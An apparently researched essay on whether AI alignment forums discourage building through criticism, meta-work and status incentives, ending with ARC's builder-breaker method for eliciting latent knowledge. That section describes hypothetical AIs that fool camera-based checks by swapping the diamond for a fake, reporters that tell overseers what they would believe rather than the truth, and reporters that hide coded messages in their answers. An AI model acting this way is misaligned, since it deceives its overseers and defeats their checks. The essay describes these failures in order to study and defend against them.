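# Criticism, meta-work and building in AI alignment research

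## The complaint and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when those systems are very capable. Researchers at companies, universities and small non-profits work on it, and for years they have argued about it on a few public internet forums. Some participants complain that this community criticises every plan, debates strategy and recruits new people, which discourages people from building and testing anything. Others answer that an unnoticed flaw in an alignment method may be fatal, so the field needs harsh criticism and still gets too little of it.

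The complaint arises in situations like this one. A programmer with no contacts in the field spends three months of evenings on a plan to train an AI only to suggest courses of action, reward it for the quality of its suggestions, and let people decide which to carry out. She posts the plan on LessWrong, the largest of the forums, and has ten objections by the next evening.

Several of them could be made about almost any plan. Under one real example, *How I'd like alignment to get done (as of 2024-10-18)* (2024), a commenter called the plan the best in a while but still asked four hard questions. They asked what feedback signal trains the system, what stops Goodhart's law (a measure stops tracking its target once something optimises for the measure) from corrupting that signal, whether the system holds up among other agents, and who makes sure that the people controlling it have good aims.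 The programmer gets those four questions too. Three more people point out that raters cannot judge plans cleverer than their own, that the AI could suggest something harmless now to gain resources for later, and that a competitor will skip the human step. Two commenters link to old posts and explain how her plan repeats the mistakes in them. The tenth writes only that this will never work.

She could answer all ten, though that may take longer than writing the post did. She could cut the plan down to one piece and try it on a small model. Or she could drop the plan and look for another idea, criticise other people's ideas, get a job running courses for newcomers, or go back to her old work.

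The available advice does not settle the matter. The beginner's guide *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* recommends publishing ideas to get feedback and drop bad ones quickly, but says the fear of being wrong is hard to get over. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page from about 2016 on a site for technical explanations, advises newcomers against plans like hers. It suggests they pick one subproblem or find a demonstrable flaw in a solution already under discussion. Most proposals "get shot down", it argues, so a critic's starting premise ("this is broken") is probably true and an inventor's ("this works") is probably false. A reader commented that the page risked sounding condescending, and that many plausible approaches would look like attempts to solve everything at once because they divide the problem differently than the page's author did.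 The author conceded that the page was problematic and edited it, then asked what else one should do about people who think they have solved alignment in fifteen seconds.

The programmer's post is a *proposal*, a stated plan, method or research agenda meant to help with alignment. A *critique* is a stated reason to think that a proposal or argument fails, whatever its tone. Nine of her ten comments are critiques; the tenth is not, because it gives no reason. If she tests a piece of the plan, she is doing *object-level work*, which is work on the problem itself, such as proving a result, running an experiment or building a tool. *Meta-work* is work about the work: recruiting, training, fundraising, strategy, and discussion of how research should be done. The job with the courses would be *field-building*, the part of meta-work that brings people, money and organisations into a field.

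A good critique is often object-level work, though it is easy to lump it together with meta-work as "not building". Someone who proves that a proposed safeguard fails has learned something about the problem. *The Alignment Journal* (2026), by the editors of a new peer-reviewed venue, asks for more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can state. A thread about whether the field has too many theorists is meta-work, whether or not it is critical, because it is about the field rather than the problem.

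### The forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the blog posts on reasoning he had been writing since 2006. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, by the site's lead administrator, still gives the site's purpose as perfecting the art of human rationality, though one reader objected in a comment that most new posts are about AI. The EA Forum is the equivalent site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. People discuss careers, grants and organisations there as well as research.

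The Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*, and replaced a smaller site from around 2015. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, named making it easier for newcomers to start technical research as one core goal, but few people can post there directly. When the LessWrong team, which runs both sites, updated its *Welcome & FAQ!* in 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and professional alignment researchers did not automatically qualify. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. An outsider can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong immediately while reviewers take up to three days to accept or reject it for the Alignment Forum. A newcomer's proposal therefore meets its first readers on LessWrong, unless the moderators there reject it. They reject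 some first posts, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* gives "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" as one of their standard reasons.

The FAQ also reports a small survey from the forum's test phase. The team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. New theoretical research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and why people pursue which agenda scored nearly as high, at 4.1. The respondents had chosen to test a discussion site, so their answers are weak evidence about the field at large.

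Much of this work appeared on forums before anyone reviewed it elsewhere, partly because there was little interest in it elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Exceptions included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published on the dangers of advanced AI in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. The forum's builders also preferred a forum. They argued in the FAQ that immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking would serve a young field better than journals or conferences.

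Publishing quickly had drawbacks. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Two of them wanted more contact with academia. Sharing work only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum spares authors from having to fit academic norms, but the work gets less peer review and is on average of lower quality. The founders of the Alignment Journal take a similar view in *An Alignment Journal*, their 2026 plan for it. They write that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the literature, machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains, and online posts spread fast but rarely get deep expert review unless they are among the most popular. The journal has begun to invite selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

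For most of the period that people complain about, comments did much of the job that referees do elsewhere, but there was no editor. An editor picks reviewers who know the subject, tells the author which objections she has to answer, and closes the discussion when it stops being useful. On a forum, anyone can object and nobody decides whether an answer was good enough, so the programmer has ten objections and no reliable way to tell which two are serious.

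### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that the field discourages building usually mean at least one of three things, and often slide between them.

One claim is that criticism deters builders. Objections take time to answer and can embarrass the author, and people who see others receive ten of them may decide not to post. In 2025, LessWrong's moderators banned a prolific critic partly because of the burden his comments placed on other authors. Some add that finding flaws earns more standing than building does. If this claim is right, people should post fewer proposals where critical comments are frequent or take a lot of work to answer, and better rules for comments should help.

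Pessimism could deter builders even if nobody criticised their work. A person who comes to believe that nearly all approaches are hopeless, or that only a complete solution counts, may never get as far as a proposal. *Part 2*, a self-described rant on LessWrong's research culture, describes one such case first-hand. Its author had absorbed from the site the ideas that serious people work alignment out from nothing, that most researchers avoid the hard problems in favour of easy publications, and that ordinary trial and error will not be enough. They ended up, in their words, "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". Joining an alignment programme and seeing researchers build on earlier work, run experiments and make modest improvements changed their mind. This is one person's account, and the author says it describes how they took these ideas, not what the writers meant. Still,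 nobody in the account attacks a proposal of theirs, so gentler comments would not have helped much.

The remaining claim is that meta-work absorbs people who would otherwise build, which can happen without anyone being discouraged. Someone who runs a training course may be cheerful and well regarded but have no time left for research. Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?* describes two approaches, and its author admits to going back and forth between them. One is to make the route into the field pleasant, with good introductions, coaching and events, and trust that a better community will do better work. The other is to accept that time is short and capable people are few, and have almost all of them work directly on the problem. A handful of McLean's interviewees leaned towards the second view and objected to his whole project because they thought people in AI safety spend too long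 on theories of impact, meaning accounts of how a given piece of work would reduce the danger. Some EA writers use the term "meta trap" for the risk that meta-work keeps producing more meta-work. Ryan Kidd, who declares his own interest as a founder and field-builder, dissents in *AI safety undervalues founders*, where he argues that the field gives people like him too little credit.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A polite and optimistic field could still lose its best engineers to recruiting work, and harsh comments could drive people away from a field that has no recruiters. An argument for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the rest. One problem can also lead to another, as when someone loses hope in research and takes up field-building instead.

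### The case that the field criticises too little

The opposing view is that someone has to find the flaw beforehand, because if a very capable system pursues the wrong goals, its developers may get no chance to correct the mistake. Rude reviewers don't make a bridge less safe, but missing a crack can. On this view, the ten objections are a service, and an author who gives up after hearing them has mostly saved everyone time.

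The complaint also tends to leave out the effort that criticism takes. The Arbital page points out that experienced people have already sat through a dozen terrible proposals for a total solution and are tired. *Monthly Doom Argument Threads* calls for the community to collect the strongest arguments for pessimism in one place, because pasting them in would be much easier than explaining to each newcomer why their solution fails.

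There is also some reason to think that criticism is scarcest where it matters most. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who, around EA?*, a post on the EA Forum, reports little public evaluation of longtermist organisations (those that prioritise the long-run future, including AI safety groups) and suggests that the people able to evaluate them are their social peers. A commenter went further and claimed that people in AI safety barely engage with criticism even when it is well written and comes from qualified people. The commenter's example was a series of critical posts about deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI might only pretend to share its developers' goals. By the commenter's count, at least one of those posts drew no more than one or two thoughtful replies. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that too many people defer to a few leading thinkers. His sample was small and not representative,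 and he could not get anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work several interviewees criticised, to take part.

Each side could be right about the part of the field it looks at. Newcomers may get more objections than they can use, while established researchers and organisations get fewer than they need. "Too much criticism" and "too little criticism" are claims about an average, and the average probably isn't what matters.

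### Why the dispute is hard to settle

An idea may be sound or unsound, and people may pursue it or drop it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Pursued | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound idea** | Rightly pursued: the field gains a result that others can inspect | Wrongly stopped: the field loses a result and nobody sees the loss |
| **Unsound idea** | Wrongly pursued: people waste effort, or rely on a method that fails | Rightly stopped: the field saves the effort and nobody sees the saving |

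The cases in the right-hand column are hard to tell apart, because an idea that critics were wrong to stop leaves the same record as one they were right to stop: a post, some objections, and then silence. Distinguishing them would require doing the work the author abandoned. Ideas that people never posted leave no record.

Even if most abandoned ideas were bad, critics may have stopped a large share of the good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers post 200 proposals, of which 10 are sound. Critics stop 90% of the unsound ones (171) and 40% of the sound ones (4). A critic who looked back over the 175 dropped proposals would feel vindicated, since only about 2% were sound, but the field would have lost four of its ten sound ideas.

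How bad that is depends on how much we lose by pursuing an unsound idea and by dropping a sound one. Let *p* be the probability that an idea is sound, *V* the gain from pursuing it if it is, and *C* the loss from pursuing it if it is not. Pursuing it is worthwhile when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). If "pursue" means a month of experiments on a small model, and a sound idea would be worth fifty times that month, a 2% chance is enough. If "pursue" means relying on the idea to control a dangerous system, and we would lose fifty times as much from failure as we would gain from success, the idea needs about a 98% chance of being sound. I suspect much of the quarrel comes from one side picturing the month of experiments and the other picturing the dangerous system.

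Institutions sometimes choose openly which error they prefer. A comment under the Alignment Forum's FAQ says researchers should be able to trust that everything they read on the site will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", which here means good posts that reviewers keep out. This error does fairly little harm because a post that the Alignment Forum turns away can stay on LessWrong, whereas research that its author abandons has no such fallback.

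Asking people has a related problem, because those best placed to report a deterrent effect have left. McLean interviewed experts who had stayed. *Part 2* describes a period of doing nothing, but it was written only after its author had joined a programme and started doing something. A reader who had the same reaction and went back to an ordinary software job would have had little reason to write a post about it.

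## Why finding flaws can earn more standing than building

The programmer with ten objections could drop her plan and criticise other people's. Some people think this would do more for her reputation than carrying out her plan. Holly Elmore, a writer in the EA movement, complains in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024) that EA and the LessWrong community protect "gadflies" and punish people who do things. A commenter agreed that critics gain more social capital than doers, but would not name examples because those critics had more social capital than the commenter did. Another commenter, replying to Ryan Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), wrote that AI safety "vastly undervalues building things" compared with winning on intellectual status ladders such as posting on LessWrong.

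Here, "standing" means what others in the field will give someone because of their reputation, such as attention, invitations, jobs and grants. Nobody in these discussions measured it.

### Kidd's case for founders

Kidd is a physicist by training. According to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he left academia to become co-executive director of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. His *AI safety undervalues founders* makes the most detailed case that the field's status ranking is wrong. He argues that researchers and prolific writers rank highest, while people who found organisations or build up the field rank lower. Research jobs tend to bring more pay, better offices and easier access to advisers, so an ambitious newcomer does best by becoming a researcher. Many of the successful founders he lists, including Yudkowsky, have research-heavy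 jobs. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours almost always picks founders of this kind when it interviews founders on its podcast.

Kidd blames this partly on history. Academics and individual technology workers started EA and the rationalist movement around LessWrong, and both cultures came to admire "wizard power" (making an original research contribution) more than "king power" (raising and directing an army of researchers). Grantmakers also slowed the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose, which discouraged people from starting ambitious ones.

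His other explanation, under the heading "anti-correlated attributes", is that the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory. Those traits rarely come with a talent for winning over investors and shipping a rough first product. A field that attracts people because they worry about AI will therefore attract few natural founders unless it tries to. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument from status. If worried people seldom want to found things, founders would be scarce even in a field that honoured them.

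Kidd wants podcasts and careers guides to feature founders, funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and the field's shared offices to hold events for potential founders. He calls his conflict of interest "obvious" and describes the post as a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than he would like. His figures are growth rates for MATS, which don't measure anyone's status.

He also separates builders from others in an unusual way. Among the people he considers undervalued are those who run courses, incubators and offices, which this report counts as meta-work. He considers some researchers who run experiments and write software overvalued, though most people would call them builders. Someone could accept everything in the post and still deny that critics outrank builders. The post supports that claim only where it says that the field over-rewards prolific writing.

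### The replies to Kidd

Oliver Habryka, who announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, replied to Kidd that many more people should found organisations but that the post's arguments were weak. An AI safety non-profit doesn't lose customers when its work is bad, as a company would, so its founder needs an independent sense of which problems matter and whether the work is helping. Habryka wants founders to develop and demonstrate that judgement by writing publicly, or at least to spend a substantial time under a mentor who has it. He expects young founders who lack it to end up making vaguely safety-related training environments and selling them to the big AI companies.

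If Habryka is right, the status of writers is useful, because public writing lets funders see how a would-be founder thinks before giving them money. Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas on other people, but can do so without publishing research or posting on forums. He also thinks people with no research skills can successfully run organisations for advocacy, training or products.

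Other replies give some evidence about the status ladder. A founder from Redwood, a research organisation, defended chief executives who stay close to the research. But the founder also admitted to doing more original intellectual work than was best for Redwood, and said that the community's status gradients probably made their decisions worse. This admission is more persuasive than Kidd's testimony because the founder benefits from the ladder. But Neel, a MATS mentor, thought that founding an organisation was already "pretty high status", at least for someone who seems to have momentum.

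The sharpest criticism was of MATS. A commenter, Jeremy, wrote that the programme had kicked out nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems and taken on many who worked on "useless but easy problems". Five hours later Jeremy added a note that the comment had too much karma (the score from readers' votes) and was "a very low effort criticism without argument". Kidd explained that the complaint referred to two mentors, whose research he considered important, and that a committee with experts in their field had informed a hard decision. Jeremy confirmed this and later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still held that people such programmes recruit tend to slide from the hard problem to an easier one.

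This is only one comment, but it illustrates Elmore's complaint well. Readers rewarded an accusation more than its author thought it deserved. The author then said so publicly, which suggests the community also has habits that discourage low-effort criticism.

Habryka also criticized the quality of the participants. He thought it had fallen over several cohorts, and said that half of them could not really explain by the end why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, because MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and its measures of technical ability, such as mentors' ratings and a coding test, had risen. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were applying to advance their careers. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but said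 that the fourth also had more very incompetent people and that most of the eighth were very concerned about the danger from AI.

Kidd agreed that more and more of his mentors want people who can run experiments and care less about whether those people know the strategic arguments. He considers this an improvement, and Habryka does not. They mostly agree about what MATS has become but disagree about which work deserves credit.

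### How credit reaches the flaw

Suppose the programmer tries part of her plan on a small model and it works. This shows only that it works on that model in the cases she tested. The plan is meant for systems far more capable than any she can use, so neither she nor her readers can check whether it would work on those. Now suppose a commenter describes a harmful suggestion that her human raters would approve. Readers can follow the example and see that it is a problem, perhaps in ten minutes.

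People mostly give credit for what they can verify while they are paying attention. A commenter who finds a flaw in a programmer's post gets credit that evening, but the programmer has to wait for a test that nobody can run yet, and by the time someone can, few people will remember the post. Newcomers who see this happen a few times learn that a good objection gets them noticed faster than a good attempt, and some of them act on it, even if nobody involved has bad motives.

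In many other fields, practical results interrupt this process, such as a product selling or a bridge staying up. A commenter on Kidd's post wrote that, in place of a market, AI safety non-profits have funders, the AI companies and "Bay Area prestige gradients". All of these depend on people's opinions of the work. Neel made a similar point about founders, who often get no clear feedback from reality when they make a wrong decision.

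Critics also look good because most proposals fail. In the previous section's invented example, only 10 of 200 proposals are sound. Someone who writes "this won't work" under every proposal without reading it is right 190 times, or 95% of the time. The critics in that example did much better work, stopping 171 of the 190 unsound proposals and letting 6 of the 10 sound ones through, but they were right only 177 times, or 88.5% of the time. Readers who judge critics by how often they turned out to be right will therefore rank the person who read nothing above them. Readers can avoid this by crediting only criticisms that give specific reasons, or by asking which good ideas a critic recognised early.

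But the incentive favours any work that readers can check quickly, including a tidy experiment as well as a flaw. Another MATS mentor observed that even when mentors want participants to think carefully, participants' careers benefit most from "legible" projects, whose results outsiders can see and judge. This mentor had begun to select people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme. Jeremy's "useless but easy problems" may come from the same pressure, since someone who wants both to build and to get credit has a reason to choose a problem where success will be visible.

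The mechanism predicts many quick objections and easy experiments, but few slow attempts at the hard part. People on both sides of Kidd's thread seem to describe something closer to this than to the simple claim that critics earn more standing than builders. The mechanism also implies that the critic's advantage shrinks as experiments become more informative. Evan Hubinger, one of McLean's interviewees, defended earlier theoretical work by arguing that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

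### Experiments on how people see and weigh critics

Psychologists have tested part of the claim. In "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), Teresa Amabile examined whether people think a negative reviewer is smarter than a positive one. According to The Dish (2014), she took two book reviews by the same reviewer from one issue of The New York Times, removed the name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. She then showed excerpts to 55 students and asked them to judge the reviewer's intelligence. They rated the negative reviewer as smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, and most called that reviewer more competent. Because one person had written both original reviews, the ratings didn't reflect a real difference in ability between two writers.

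They also found the negative reviewer crueller and less warm. According to the abstract, excerpted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers came across as significantly less likeable. The abstract also mentions apparently contradictory results from earlier research, which Amabile attributed to differences in method.

Researchers have also studied whether people use criticism to their advantage. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) summarises an earlier article by Amabile, in which people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had higher status than they did. In 2008, Bryan Gibson and Oberlander also studied hypercriticism as a way of trying to look smart. A junior researcher writing comments that senior ones will read is in much the same position as Amabile's raters.

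Her students are a weaker match for forum readers because they knew nothing else about the reviewer and had no stake in the books. Regular LessWrong readers know many commenters by reputation, can check a technical objection, and can read the author's reply underneath. The effect is probably strongest on people who can't follow the argument and have to judge by manner, as many newcomers do. Standing also depends on more than seeming clever. In a field this small, people choose their colleagues, and being thought cruel could hurt a critic's standing more than being thought clever helps it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* warns academics that writing a savage review makes a bad impression.

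A negative reviewer who seems more intelligent does not necessarily judge better. In the opening chapter of *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg offers what the book's introduction calls initial evidence that optimistic and benevolent judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately.

The experiment closest to a research forum is "Conservatism Gets Funded?" by Lane and colleagues. It took place in two real grant competitions at a leading research university, with more than $250,000 in awards. The 369 evaluators came from seven universities and reviewed 97 projects, producing 761 evaluator-proposal pairs. After an evaluator had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them scores from others, controlling whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and measured whether the evaluator changed their mind.

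According to the account on Roberto's management blog, negative information influenced decisions more than positive information of comparable size. Evaluators who saw higher or similar scores wrote shorter comments and focused more on things like their confidence or their consistency with other reviewers, which did not lead them to think further about the proposal. The account suggests that reviewers worry more about backing a bad project than about missing a good one.

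These were experts judging new research ideas with money at stake, so the result should carry over better than Amabile's. The evaluators saw scores, whereas forum readers see reasons and can reject poor ones, which should make unfounded negativity less powerful on a forum. But every evaluator had to give a score, while forum readers who like a proposal can move on without saying so, which should make criticism more prominent. The study doesn't show whether harsh scorers gained standing. It shows that negative opinions have more influence, which would give critics more power over what happens to a proposal even if nobody admired them for it.

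### Silent agreement and paid criticism

In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that people in communities like his voice their disagreement but keep their agreement to themselves. Suppose 40 people read the programmer's plan and 25 of them think some piece of it is worth trying. If ten of the other 15 criticise it and none of the 25 comment, she sees ten people against the plan and nobody in favour. Votes help a little, since readers can approve of a post without writing anything. But an upvote doesn't show her which piece they liked, and it doesn't improve the reputation of the reader who recognised a good idea.

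In 2022 EA ran a contest that paid for critiques of the movement. People often cite this as a sign that EA rewards fault-finding, and it did pay for it while the contest ran. But the contest could also suggest that EA had too little criticism, because organisers have little reason to pay for something they already get enough of. The contest also sought criticism of EA itself rather than of a newcomer's research plan.

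Elmore responds to this culture by arguing that criticism must "pay rent". In *Criticism is sanctified in EA* she asks EA readers to judge a critique as they would a charity, by weighing the good it does against the time it takes, the distraction it causes and the harm it does to morale. Even a correct critique may not be worth the interruption. She thinks people skip this comparison because criticizing and giving way to criticism both look virtuous, while nobody keeps track of the grants or partnerships that doers give up. A commenter added that in a fair share of the cases they knew from the inside, the loudest critic had an undisclosed grudge, such as having been fired by the project. Comment threads generally lack the procedures that grantmakers usually have for declaring such conflicts.

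Several people disagreed with her. One pointed out that scientists have peer review and journalists have fact-checkers, while EA mostly relies on some reader caring enough to find an error and write it up. If the community stops giving such readers special standing, this commenter argued, false claims will go uncorrected and influence decisions about millions of dollars. Another doubted that gadflies are safe. LessWrong's members and administrators had spent many hundreds of hours arguing with one persistent critic about his style, and the moderators had acted against him more than once before they banned him in 2025.

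A third reply questioned the impression that critics dominate EA, because most of the doing happens away from the forum and most of the criticism happens on it. A person who knows the movement through the forum will therefore think it consists of critics. The same applies to AI safety, where an engineer who spends a year on a tool may post about it once. When one commenter tried to list the most prestigious people in EA, all of them had earned their standing by doing things. The person who had claimed otherwise answered that those people did their great deeds long ago, so their example might not help anyone starting now.

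McLean's interviews offer a rough check on the complaint from outside the comment threads. He asked all 17 experts what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine named too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and eight said the community was too insular. The themes he reports include neither too much criticism nor a lack of respect for builders. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because McLean did not ask about it and warns that experts who didn't raise a view may still hold it. Alex Turner came closest to making the complaint when he faulted people for trusting long, abstract arguments and "not looking for ways to actually test these theories". Adam Gleave wanted people to be less afraid of criticising AI companies that do too little for safety. Elmore was also interviewed, and the mistakes McLean records from her concern insularity and a preference for technical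 work that people happen to enjoy.

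## How one objection can defeat a research proposal

Unlike the forums, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has rules for deciding whether an objection to a proposal succeeds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano founded ARC, a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. ARC's method fits that reputation, because a researcher can use it to reject an idea without writing code.

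Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the method as a game between a *builder*, who proposes an algorithm, and a *breaker*, who looks for a case in which it fails. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way to train an AI.
2. The breaker describes a hypothetical situation in which the training might fail.
3. The builder says what the AI should learn to do in that situation.
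4. The breaker describes something bad that the AI could learn instead while still doing well in training.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself.
6. If the builder wins that argument, the breaker looks for another case. If the breaker wins, the builder revises the proposal or discards it for a new one.

They repeat this until they have a proposal that nobody can break despite trying hard, or a case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and makes them doubt that a solution exists. A proposal that survives is ready for practical tests. Under the *worst-case standard*, a proposal is unsatisfactory if it fails in any plausible story, so the breaker never has to show that the failure is likely.

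### The guarded diamond

Suppose an AI is built to guard a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The AI searches through possible plans, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might look good only because they involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

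The part of the AI that predicts the video has to account for such a trick to get the video right, so it must contain information about the trick somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting that information *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

The builder's first proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't supply correct answers for complicated plans, so they train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and everyone is confident about what happened. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also be honest in the hard ones. This is plausible because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and translating this into words may be the most natural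 way to answer.

The breaker then imagines that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to calculate the probabilities of unknown values from known ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". An honest reporter would search the predictor's variables for the diamond and set the person's variable to match. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the *direct translator*. The breaker's bad alternative is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

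In the easy cases, a person would correctly judge what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If people label a few examples wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. Later the strong AI finds a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator would answer no, but the human simulator answers yes, so the company goes ahead with the plan.

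The breaker wins the round even if the builder objects that a real AI would be messier than a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that it would be, but they think it might well reason like one about some things some of the time, and the proposal has to work in that case, however unlikely it is. They would also find it strange if a method that worked on messy systems failed on such a simple one.

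A breaker must argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly, which is more than most of the programmer's ten commenters did. The breaker can leave details vague only if he could fill them in on request.

The builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But training could instead produce one that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of but misses a trick based on physics that no person knows. The builder therefore gives people AI assistants to help them learn the physics. The breaker answers that ordinary AI training may acquire such knowledge with far less computing power than any process people can follow, so the assistants could need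 much more computing power than the AI they are meant to check. Finally, the builder lets people adopt the best model of the world that the available computing power can find, and the breaker replies that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

All these proposals fail, but the breaker needs a stranger story each time. A tally of rejected ideas would miss this progress.

### What ARC gains and what it may miss

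ARC says in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, a short statement on its website, that it can consider many ideas quickly because it can rule out most algorithms on paper. It admits that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

The first proposal for the vault shows how that could happen. Suppose real neural networks nearly always learn the direct translator, because translating is easier for them than simulating a person. The builder's simple training scheme would then work, but the builder would still have dropped it because of the breaker's story. Nobody would have broken a rule or made an error of logic, and only an experiment could show that the dropped scheme worked.

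Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also hope that the worst case will be easier to work on than the realistic one, because they can test ideas on very simple examples without waiting for experiments. They wrote that even some of the simplest defeated approaches seemed likely to play a role in a practical attempt at alignment, though someone who saw only the counterexamples could easily conclude that those approaches were useless.

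### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited other people to be the builders and paid for proposals, unlike EA's contest that year, which paid for critiques. ARC received 197 proposals and, according to its *ELK prize results*, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

A proposal could win a prize without working, as long as ARC thought it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions.

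One prizewinning idea is to penalise reporters during training if their answers jump when the world changes only a little. In the example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond in its place. He raises it faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. What happens in the room hardly differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter's answers hardly change, but a human simulator switches from reporting the diamond missing to reporting it safe. To apply the penalty, training needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the most direct method is to compare the predictor's internal states. This method fails if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state even when it represents an enormous change in the world.

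Other entrants wanted to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could still earn this reward by hiding a code in its phrasing. ARC thought such codes would nearly always be possible, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that they defeated. Some entrants found ways to block simple codes, and to defeat their versions ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in made-up answers about things the video doesn't settle, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra pessimistic assumption and awarded those entrants prizes despite the objection.

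In effect, ARC paid people for making the breaker's job harder. This gives credit for partial progress, which is impossible if any objection is enough to reject a proposal. ARC also warned that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, and admitted that it made fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards.

Several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Perhaps ARC had already found most of the obvious ideas, or the entrants may have thought alike because they had all read the same report.

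### Ten critics with a veto

The programmer's commenters don't follow ARC's rules. Suppose each of the ten decides whether her plan has a fatal flaw, and she drops it if even one says yes. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the commenters judge independently.

If her plan is sound and each of the ten critics wrongly sees a fatal flaw 10% of the time, the plan survives only if all ten get it right. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the plan is unsound and each critic finds a real flaw 30% of the time, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one finds a flaw about 97% of the time.

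Now suppose she drops the plan only if at least two critics object. A sound plan survives if none or exactly one of them does:

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 74%

The critics catch an unsound plan with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 85%

Applied to the first section's 200 invented proposals, 10 of them sound, the two rules would on average fill its table of errors like this:

| Rule | Sound, pursued | Sound, dropped | Unsound, pursued | Unsound, dropped |
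|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 184.6 |
| Two objections needed | 7.4 | 2.6 | 28.4 | 161.6 |

Requiring a second objection saves about four sound proposals and lets through 23 more unsound ones. This is worthwhile if the gain from pursuing a sound idea is more than about six times the loss from pursuing an unsound one. The earlier example put the gain at fifty times the loss for a month of experiments on a small model, so the field should clearly wait for a second objection in that case. For a method that will control a dangerous system, the single veto is better, but it still lets through more unsound proposals than sound ones, so the lack of an objection from ten people is not enough reason to rely on the method.

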